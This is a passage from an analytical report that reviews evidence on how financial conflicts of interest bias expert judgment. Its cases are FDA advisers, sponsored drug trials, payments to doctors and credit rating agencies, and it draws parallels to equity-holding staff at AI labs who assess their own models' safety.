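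If the contrast is real, it weakens the argument that companies simply hire people who already favour the industry in general. Such people should be at least as common among those who work for several companies, yet that group did not clearly favour the sponsor. A company may still invite a doctor onto its advisory board because she already thinks highly of that particular company's drug, perhaps after using it in her own research.

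#### What this implies for a shareholder in one company

An engineer whose wealth is mostly in her own lab's shares is like a committee member with ties only to the sponsor. She also works for the lab, which is something like serving on a sponsor's advisory board. The FDA evidence therefore gives some reason to expect her to lean towards approving the lab's models.

Owning shares in several labs might reduce that lean when she judges a single model, because a delay at one lab could help its competitors. It would reduce the lean much less when she judges whether the whole industry should slow down. Rejecting one drug usually leaves the market open for others, but a finding that advanced AI is too dangerous could lower the value of every lab.

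The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI developers. When Lurie and colleagues did their study, the FDA automatically excluded members who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in a company that the meeting could affect. The data therefore leave out the people with the largest stakes. At the offer price, the average Anthropic employee's awards were worth more than 400 times the dollar limit, and they probably exceed 15% of most employees' net worth. Studies of FDA votes, like the experiments, cannot show how large the bias is at such stakes.

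### Whether the best experts have the most ties

Drug companies and the FDA want advice from the same specialists. An analysis for the FDA, described in The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers*, concluded that conflict-free committees would be expensive to assemble and would probably exclude many of the most qualified candidates. Lurie and colleagues noted that in 7 of the 16 committees they studied, no more than 20% of appearances involved a declared tie, which suggests that largely independent committees are possible in some fields.

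Joseph Golec and James Cooper argue that excluding experts with ties could make committees worse. Their report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015), analyzed more than 5,700 votes on 416 drug evaluations and found that members with conflicts of interest were about 40% less likely to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. An earlier analysis of the same votes had found no significant difference between members with and without conflicts. Golec and Cooper used the agency's decisions as a measure of the right answer because its own scientists evaluate many drugs and take no money from companies.

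The FDA's decision is not an independent check on the vote, because the agency hears the committee's advice first. Agreement with approvals is also an ambiguous sign of skill, because a member who always voted yes would never disagree with one. A better test of expertise would compare votes with what later happened to the drugs, such as withdrawals over safety. Golec and Cooper did not find that members with conflicts were more likely to vote yes, and if anything they were less likely to. But their sample had far fewer votes than Pham-Kanter's, and comparing members with any conflict to those with none could hide an effect limited to exclusive ties.

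Several of the organisations behind this research have interests of their own. Golec and Cooper's institute belongs to a university centre that accepts corporate donations, and a Pfizer lawyer sat on its board of overseers. The FDA paid for the study by Ackerley and colleagues, which supported the agency's position, and Public Citizen has campaigned against industry influence for decades. Each result suited the organisation behind it. The researchers may still be right, but their disagreement over similar votes shows how much the results depend on choices such as which ties to group together.

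### Guidelines, reviews and opinion pieces

Experts with industry ties also write clinical guidelines, which recommend treatments to doctors, as well as editorials and reviews in medical journals. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of research on all of these. The relative risks compare how often documents with and without financial conflicts of interest recommended a drug or device, except in the last row, which compares the votes of individual committee members.

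| Type of document or vote | Evidence | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Does the interval include no effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical guidelines | 4 studies, 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | yes |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 studies, 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | yes |
| Opinion pieces | 4 studies, 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | yes |
| Narrative reviews | 4 studies, 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | yes |
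| All four types together | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | no |
| Individual committee votes | 3 studies, 17,816 votes | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 | no |

None of the four document types gives a statistically significant result on its own, but all four estimates point in the same direction, and together they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to combine them only after seeing the data. The result for individual votes is the most precise, but it does not independently confirm the earlier findings, because the review used data from Lurie and Pham-Kanter.

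Even a precise estimate could be misleading, because in 15 of the 21 studies the documents with and without conflicts of interest could have differed in other ways, such as the drugs they discussed. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023), written by frequent critics of conflicts of interest in guidelines, also describes the extent of their influence on recommendations as uncertain.

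Opinion pieces have by far the largest estimate. Taken at face value, it means that every 2.3 pieces by authors with conflicts contain one more favourable recommendation than the same number by authors without them. The studies' results varied widely, so the true effect could be much smaller. A larger effect for editorials than for guidelines would still make sense, because the author of an editorial can choose which evidence to discuss, while a guideline panel often has to follow a fixed method. The experiment with forensic experts is consistent with this. A lab's overall statement that a model is safe enough may be closer to an editorial than to a guideline.

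Some of the research probably underestimates the effect of industry ties because authors do not declare all of them. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2013) examined 45 Danish guidelines, only one of which had a conflict-of-interest statement. It found that 135 of the 254 guideline authors (53%) had ties to drug companies. A study that relied on the guidelines' own statements would have counted nearly all of them as independent. Only 10 of the 135 held shares, while 83 were consultants, advisory board members or employees. Evidence from guidelines is therefore mostly about fees and working relationships rather than equity.

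The results also do not separate the influence of money from that of professional loyalty. In a single study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist among their authors were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Radiologists may earn money from screening, but they may also believe in it because they have spent their careers finding tumours.

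Stricter rules might reduce the bias, though the evidence is also indirect. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) compared organisations by how comprehensive their conflict-of-interest policies were. According to its summary, guidelines from organisations with more comprehensive policies made 9% fewer positive recommendations about patented products and 32% more negative ones. But organisations that adopt such policies may already be more sceptical of industry. Of 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 25 still produced a guideline in which most members disclosed ties.

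### Speakers, patient representatives and future work

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether committee members' ties affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

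Selection probably explains much of the gap between speakers and members. The FDA chooses and screens its committee members, but a company can look for patients who have done well on its drug and pay for their trip. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting. Such speakers may be sincere and could have testified just as favourably if they had paid their own fares, but the audience still hears from an unrepresentative group.

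Advisers can also have industry ties through organisations they work with. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently, but their findings show that a member can count as independent in a study of personal finances while working closely with a group the sponsor funds.

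Direct ties have become less common on some committees. According to an analysis cited by PharmaVoice, the rate of conflicts on the FDA's vaccine committee fell from 11% in 2000 to zero in 2024. This may make the committees more independent, but it also gives researchers fewer votes by members with ties to compare with those of other members.

Disclosure can also miss future payments. According to GAO, the FDA's form covers consulting work and grants that members have or are negotiating, so it would not capture work they only hope a company will offer after the vote. If a doctor with such hopes leans towards the sponsor, a study of declared ties will count her as independent and understate the difference between members with and without financial interests.

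## Industry-funded trials and payments to doctors

The outside experts who advise the FDA on a drug vote on evidence that comes mostly from its manufacturer. If funding biases that evidence, even an adviser with no industry ties can reach a biased conclusion. Readers of an AI lab's safety report have the same problem, because the lab usually ran the tests.

### Sound methods and favourable results

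The main review of this research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, which, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that its drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

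Only four papers compared findings about harm, the outcome most like an AI risk judgment. Their combined relative risk was 1.37, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so funding could have had a large effect in either direction or none.

Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. Reviewers use standard checks for bias, such as whether a trial assigned patients at random, whether people were kept unaware of who received which treatment (blinding), and how many patients dropped out. Industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding. But the checks assess only how well a trial answered its question, not who chose the question or how many other trials the company ran and never published.

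The gap could also arise without bias if companies mostly test drugs that work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 364 of 409 industry-sponsored trials (89%) favoured the sponsor's product, but successful drugs attract both company money and citations.

A later review found weaker evidence of funder bias than Cochrane did. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies covering 2,725 trials and found no significant link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. However, in a comparison planned in advance, trials with a high risk of influence by the funder exaggerated the effect by 12% on average (3% to 21%). If that is right, control over the design and analysis matters more than the source of the money, and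 a lab that tests its own model has complete control over both the design and the analysis.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

Different organisations often test the same two drugs against each other. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) uses such trials to separate the effect of the sponsor from the quality of the drug. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

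Oostrom applied this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counted as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer funded the trial or had ties to an author. Oostrom then calculated how much better each drug performed than its comparator when it was sponsored and when it was not. The figures for paroxetine, an antidepressant, are the percentages of patients whose symptoms fell by at least half.

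| Trials of paroxetine against placebo | Paroxetine | Placebo | Paroxetine's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paroxetine sponsored | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Paroxetine not sponsored | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two advantages, 14 percentage points. Across all pairs, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when sponsored. The average drug beat the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations, so the sponsorship effect was about half that size.

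Sponsorship was not random, so the trials could still have differed in other ways. Sponsored trials were about four years earlier on average, but the effect was still 0.14 after Oostrom allowed for the time since each drug's approval. Differences in dose, trial length and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained almost none of the effect. Most of the trials were of antidepressants, and the antipsychotic trials alone showed no significant effect.

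Unpublished trials explain much more of why published trials tend to favor the sponsor's drug. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and each manufacturer runs four trials comparing them. By chance, each company's drug wins two of its four trials. If both companies publish only their wins, the journals will contain four trials, all won by the sponsor's drug, and each could pass every standard check.

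Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more were probably missing, since the data included results for only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each of the 77 represented four such trials, the reduction would be about 50%. If three trials were missing for every trial in the data, published or not, the reduction would be about 90%. Oostrom concludes that non-publication explains most of the effect, but these estimates are imprecise and assume that the missing trials resemble the 77.

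From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered before they enrolled patients. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after that, as we would expect if non-publication was the main cause, but other transparency rules also changed in the same years.

This evidence is about what companies publish rather than what their scientists believe. A company can withhold a bad result even when its scientists fully understand what it means. But people who see only the published trials may sincerely overrate the drug. The same could happen to an engineer who sees only the test results her lab chose to circulate.

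### Meals and prescriptions

Payments to doctors bear more directly on individual judgment. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) linked 2013 payment records for 279,669 US doctors to their prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The study looked at four heavily promoted drugs. Meals made up 95% of the payments connected with these drugs and were worth less than $20 on average.

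Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often, relative to other drugs of the same type, than doctors who had received none. The last column of the table applies each odds ratio to the drug's average share of prescriptions to estimate roughly how large the difference was.

| Drug | Average share of prescriptions for its type | Odds ratio after one meal | Approximate share after one meal |
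| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

DeJong and colleagues called this an association and did not claim that the meals caused the difference in prescribing. Sales representatives may prefer to visit doctors who already like their drug, and those doctors may be more willing to have lunch with them. Many other studies have the same weakness. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses, 89 of which linked payments to more prescribing. None of the studies found only null results, but 21 had a serious risk of bias.

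Following the same doctors over time is a better test of whether payments change prescribing. *Drug firms' payments and physicians' prescribing behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) compared each doctor's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment from its maker. Prescribing rose in the months just after the payment. Paid and unpaid doctors had shown similar trends beforehand, so it is unlikely that representatives had simply picked doctors who already favoured the drug. The paid doctors also moved to slightly less effective drugs, but the difference was too small to matter much to patients. When a drug's patent expired, they switched patients to cheaper generics as quickly as other doctors.

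*Nothing for something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2025) found that prescribing of cancer drugs rose by 4% in the year after a doctor received a payment. The increase began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year. The paper also found that paid doctors began treating patients who were less likely to die, and that the extra spending on drugs did not improve survival.

The 4% increase is much smaller than most of the differences in the table. The drugs and payments differed, but part of the gap between doctors who accept meals and those who do not probably existed before the meals. The remaining effect still matters because $20 is a trivial sum to a doctor. The $5,000 disclosure threshold for US health research grants is 250 times that amount.

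### Why a small gift could matter

A meal usually comes with a sales pitch, so the doctor may learn something useful about the drug. She may also hope for further invitations or a speaking fee, or feel that she owes the representative a favour. Malmendier and Schmidt designed an experiment to isolate this last motive (*You Owe Me*, 2012). The published version involved 740 students, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (*You owe me*, 2017).

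Some of the students acted as buyers and chose between two products on behalf of another student, the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs. The buyer earned a fixed wage whatever she chose, but one of the two sellers could first send her a small sum. In the main version, neither the sellers nor the client learned which product she had picked. Buyers and sellers were also anonymous and changed partners every round, so the gift could not lead to further business. The sellers had to decide on the gift before they knew how good their products were, so it contained no information about their quality.

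Almost half of the buyers chose the gift-giver's product even when it was clearly worse, compared with less than 10% in a version of the experiment without gifts. Buyers who chose for themselves, instead of for a client who would pay, did not favour a much worse product after a gift.

Afterwards, the buyers earned money for accurately estimating how often they had chosen what the client preferred, and on average their estimates were highly accurate. The gift had apparently changed the buyers' choices but not their beliefs. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, by contrast, agents' roles led them to misjudge what a company was worth. Telling the clients about the gifts and the buyers' choices hardly changed the buyers' behaviour.

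Tripling the size of the gift reduced how often buyers favoured the giver from 68% to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that buyers expected a seller to send such a valuable gift, and so felt less grateful for it. Among doctors, however, DeJong and colleagues found that additional meals and more expensive ones were associated with more prescribing. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* reports a similar pattern for opioids and other painkillers, though it notes that companies may target doctors who already prescribe a lot.

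Employees of a frontier lab expect shares as part of their pay, so they may feel less grateful for them than a doctor feels for an unexpected lunch. But they have much more contact with their employer than a doctor has with a sales representative, and that contact may influence their judgment as well as the amount they receive.

### From funding to findings, in medicine and at AI labs

The Cochrane reviewers said a sponsor can affect a trial's outcome in several ways, including how it frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data, selects results and words the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). A lab that evaluates its own model can influence the outcome in most of the same ways.

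A drug looks better next to a weak competitor, and Oostrom found that sponsors did choose worse comparison drugs. AI developers have similar freedom in how they compare models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, the developer took some or all of its competitors' scores from other reports, whose test conditions may have been different. The developer reran the competing models under the same conditions in only eight. In a risk assessment, however, a strong comparison makes the product look safer. If a lab tests whether its model would help amateurs make a weapon, the added danger will look smaller if the comparison group already has last year's model than if it has only a search engine.

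AI labs have more freedom than drug companies in choosing which outcomes to measure. Trials of antidepressants mostly use the same few rating scales, while a lab can choose its own tests, pass marks and prompts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that small changes to a prompt can substantially affect the results. Weak prompting could make a dangerous ability seem absent, and a tester who hopes to find nothing may stop trying too soon. Fixing the method in advance would help, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for pre-registering AI evaluations. But medical journals could make registration a condition of publication, whereas labs publish their own reports without needing an editor's approval.

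Labs also have at least as much room as drug companies to leave results unpublished. A drug company that wants approval must submit trial reports to the regulator, but readers of a lab's report usually cannot tell how many tests the lab ran. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this as a threat and gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the positive one. However, a lab does not always gain by hiding an alarming result, because evidence that a model is extremely capable may attract customers as well as worry regulators.

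Evidence that funding affects the wording of conclusions is weaker. Lundh and colleagues found less agreement between results and conclusions in industry-sponsored studies (relative risk 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). But a meta-analysis by Chiu and colleagues, described in *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials*, found no significant difference in how often industry-funded and other studies presented their results misleadingly.

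*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 other studies. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs accurate measurements, even if its scientists then describe them generously. An AI developer likewise needs to know what its model can do, so its measurements may be more reliable than its summary of them. The summary leaves much room for interpretation, because there is no fixed rule for how many worrying results are compatible with "low risk".

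Bias can also enter through the choice of researcher. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them, without interfering in their work. These scientists' publications bring them promotion and more funding, so their views become more common in the field without anyone changing their mind or breaking a rule. An AI developer that picks its own outside evaluators could produce the same effect.

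Outside testing is still uncommon among open-weight developers. Only eight of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* included any third-party evaluation. Some evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both companies were its customers. It proposes that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers.

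## Credit rating agencies and stock analysts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers pay them for it. When a company or government wants to borrow from many investors at once, it issues bonds, which promise interest and repayment on fixed dates. An agency grades each bond, and a better grade lets the issuer pay less interest. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with pluses and minuses in between. Moody's uses an equivalent scale, and each step on either scale is called a notch.

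The early credit rating agencies sold manuals of ratings to investors, according to the Mercatus Center. Since the 1970s, the main agencies have used the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. An issuer who expects a poor rating can go to a competitor, and the agency typically earns its fee only if it issues the rating. The fee goes to the agency, but it may influence the analyst through her pay, promotion prospects and any shares she owns.

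### How outsiders can check a rating

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a bond will default. A single default proves little about the rating's accuracy, but outsiders can count how many of the thousands of bonds with the same grade defaulted. They can rarely check a drug committee's votes this way, and hardly ever an AI lab's estimates of catastrophic risk.

Credit ratings can rank bonds in the right order and still misstate how risky they are. Treasury & Risk (2011) reported on research into three decades of Moody's data, in which the same grade stood for very different risks. No government bond rated A had defaulted, compared with 1.8% of company bonds and 27.2% of structured products, which are securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans. Yet the Progressive Policy Institute, which defends the issuer-pays arrangement, found that better-rated mortgage securities defaulted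 less often than worse-rated ones, even in the 2008 crisis. An AI lab could likewise rank its models correctly by danger but underestimate how dangerous they all are.

The defaults alone do not show that fees were to blame, since the agencies may instead have forecast house prices badly. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where an agency's financial interest changed while the bonds stayed comparable.

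### Changing who pays

S&P switched from charging investors for corporate bond ratings to charging issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared.

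The fees are the most likely cause of the rise in S&P's ratings, because the ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had relaxed its standards for some other reason in 1974, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too. Changes in the economy cannot easily explain the rise either, because they would also have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

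Comparisons between agencies are less convincing, because the agencies also differ in their methods and staff. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's recognised default risk later than Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers, and ranked borrowers less accurately. But Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. They also found that Fitch, the third-largest agency, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

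Rating agencies paid by investors can also have conflicts of interest. Rules often limit how many low-rated bonds investors may hold, so investors can gain from a generous rating on a bond that pays high interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade such bonds. An AI evaluator paid by a lab's customers or investors could have a similar problem if those clients wanted a quick release.

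### Discretion and valuable clients

The largest errors involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The sponsor of a CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche get paid first, so it carries the least risk. The more of the CDO an agency rates AAA, the more the sponsor can sell at a low interest rate.

For *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) obtained the data that one of the three big agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs. The agency's computer model calculated how much of each CDO should be rated AAA, but its staff could change that figure. They raised it in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. Among the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the AAA share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%.

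Such adjustments could be justified if analysts knew about strengths the model missed. Griffin and Tang checked for several, including insurance and the manager's experience, and none explained the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later. The agency also departed from its published default standard. If it had followed both the model and the standard, the AAA tranches would have received BBB on average, eight notches lower.

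These results show that the discretion made the ratings worse, but they don't reveal the analysts' motives. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) offers more direct evidence on incentives. It compares two departments of one agency, one that rated new CDOs and another that monitored existing ones and had different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs for which it did so were more likely to be downgraded later. Both departments worked for the same company, so an interest in the company's overall success cannot by itself explain the difference. A lab might therefore reduce bias by separating the people who assess a model from those who have to deliver it, even if they all own shares in the lab.

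Agencies also gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, measured how much business each issuer of structured products gave each agency. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount. Such differences make it possible to separate an agency's favouritism from the issuer's quality. An increase of one standard deviation in the business an issuer and agency shared was associated with a rating improvement equivalent to 41% of the average yield spread implied by the ratings. The yield spread is the extra interest that compensates investors for risk.

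Investors seem to have noticed some of this. Efing and Hau describe research by Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan (2012), who found that buyers demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share. In India, Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, found that agencies gave higher ratings to issuers who also bought other services from them. Those issuers also defaulted more often, and the more they paid for these services, the higher their ratings and default rates were.

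An issuer can also get an overly generous rating without influencing any agency. If two agencies make honest but different mistakes about the same bond and the issuer publishes only the better rating, published ratings will be too generous on average. This practice is called rating shopping, and it resembles a lab's choice of an evaluator who already shares its views. The evidence on its importance conflicts. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found more downgrades by early 2008 among tranches with a single rating, as would be expected if issuers shopped for ratings. But in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. They also found that agencies raised their ratings above their models' results when a competitor had made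 more lenient assumptions, which is hard to explain by shopping alone.

Following one loan over time avoids much of this difficulty, because the issuer has already chosen its agency. Some loan contracts raise the interest rate when the borrower's credit rating falls. Under a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005, a cut from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, while a further cut to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies were less likely to make cuts that cost the borrower more. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, its probability was 0.67 percentage points lower per quarter, or 26% of the average probability. The effect was larger for clients likely to bring the agency more profit.

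### Moody's after its stock market listing

Moody's is the closest precedent for a judge of risk becoming a listed company. It was a division of Dun & Bradstreet, a listed business information company, which spun it off on 4 October 2000. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. In *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013) compared Moody's ratings with S&P's, as a benchmark, on 8,505 new corporate bonds that both agencies had rated, from the five years before the listing and the five years after.

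| New bonds | Moody's compared with S&P, 1995–1999 | Moody's compared with S&P, 2001–2005 | Shift in the issuer's favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.30 notches stricter | 0.29 notches more generous | 0.59 notches |
| Investment grade (rated BBB− or better by both) | 0.19 notches stricter | 0.43 notches more generous | 0.61 notches |
| High-yield (rated below BBB− by both) | 0.57 notches stricter | 0.16 notches stricter | 0.41 notches |

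After controlling for bond and issuer characteristics, the overall shift was 0.85 notches. Nearly all of it came from Moody's, because S&P's standards did not change significantly. Moody's remained slightly stricter than S&P on the riskiest bonds.

The shift looks modest in terms of defaults. In Moody's historical data, 0.76% of bonds rated A2 defaulted within seven years, compared with 0.60% of those rated one notch higher. Raising an A2 bond by 0.59 notches would make a 0.76% risk look like about 0.66%. The better rating still saved the issuer of an average bond about $260,000 a year in interest.

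Kedia and colleagues found no sign that Moody's ratings became more accurate after its listing in 2000. The ratings should have become more accurate if Moody's had been too harsh before and then corrected itself. Before the listing, Moody's tended to rate a bond higher than S&P did when share prices and company debts implied a low risk of default. This relationship weakened afterwards. The shift towards more generous ratings was also larger for bonds that defaulted within two years than for other bonds.

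Moody's became especially generous to large issuers, financial companies and clients who also sold many structured products, all of whom could bring it more business. Competition from Fitch grew in the same years, but the shift also appeared in industries where Fitch had gained little market share. Moody's ratings moved by almost half a notch even when the researchers compared only 1999 with 2001. The result for new bonds was weaker when they allowed for changes in each industry over time (p = 0.096). They also acknowledged that they had studied a single event, so another change at Moody's but not at S&P could explain the shift.

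#### Why a listing might change ratings

The new Moody's shares depended almost entirely on ratings, whereas Dun & Bradstreet's shares had depended on several businesses. Senior executives also came to own more Moody's shares. Between December 2000 and December 2002, chief executive John Rutherford's holding rose from 178,266 shares to 396,303, and that of Raymond McDaniel, who ran global ratings, rose from 74,169 to 193,070. However, the proportion of pay that Moody's gave in options did not clearly increase. Executives' larger holdings may have contributed, but pressure from investors to increase profits may have contributed too.

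Mark Froeba, a former employee, told the US commission on the financial crisis that managers had rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options, and penalised uncooperative ones. McDaniel testified that he saw no "particular difference in culture" after the listing. Brian Clarkson, another executive, said the quality of ratings mattered more than business. Froeba may have had a grievance and the executives were defending their company, so the bond data are better evidence than either side's account.

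An economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom could explain how such a change happens without anyone deciding to lower standards. If an employee has two tasks and her employer can easily measure only one, strong rewards for that one will lead her to neglect the other. Moody's could count revenue every quarter, but it took years to find out whether a rating was right. An AI lab can also track its sales and release dates much sooner than the accuracy of its safety judgments.

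The change at Moody's was somewhat like a researcher moving from Google DeepMind to a company that only does AI. Anthropic only did AI well before its listing, and its staff already held a great deal of equity. The listing mainly added a daily share price, quarterly scrutiny and an easier way for staff to sell their shares. The Moody's study cannot isolate the effect of those additions. Moody's also had no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

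#### Bonds linked to Moody's shareholders

The listing also gave Moody's two large, long-term shareholders. Between 2001 and 2010, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway owned an average of 16.4% of Moody's, and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors owned 6.9%. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) examined bonds from companies in which either shareholder had invested heavily. Relative to S&P, Moody's rated these bonds 0.47 notches more favourably than others. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's took 71 days longer.

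Three findings suggest that Berkshire and Davis did not simply pick good companies that Moody's also liked. Moody's had not favoured the same companies before its listing, its favourable ratings were not associated with a lower expected risk of default, and the advantage grew with the size and length of the shareholder's investment. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* later used a different statistical method and also found persistently inflated ratings for companies linked to Berkshire. Because it studied the same listing, it is only partly independent confirmation.

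In April 2009, Moody's cut the rating of Berkshire, one of its own shareholders, by two notches, from Aaa to Aa2 (McIntyre, 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). One highly visible downgrade during a financial crisis is compatible with smaller favours on average. There is also no evidence that anyone instructed analysts to grant such favours. Buffett testified that he did not know how Moody's assigned ratings, and one of the researchers told Forbes, "We're not Congress, we can't subpoena emails" (Fisher, 2014). Analysts could have learned from public filings what the shareholders owned.

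### Analysts and their next job

An analyst may also care about a company because she hopes to work there. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, looks at analysts who later joined a company they had rated, and compares their ratings with those of other agencies. Before they moved, these analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they covered, so they probably weren't just unusually optimistic.

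The prospect of a better job can also encourage good work. Elisabeth Kempf followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated structured products between 2000 and 2009, 67 of whom went to a major investment bank, according to ProMarket. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2017) found that banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts and concluded that these job prospects probably improve accuracy overall. Optimism helped an analyst's chances only with banks whose securities the analyst had recently rated. In an earlier draft, Kempf (2016) found that the analysts who moved to banks were more accurate than their colleagues except on securities underwritten by their future employers.

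This pattern alone does not prove that the prospect of being hired by a bank improved anyone's work, because banks would hire more accurate analysts anyway. It does suggest that an incentive to impress the whole industry differs from an incentive to please one company. An outside evaluator of AI models could appeal to many future employers by earning a reputation for finding real dangers, though a harsh report on one lab might still end her chances of working there.

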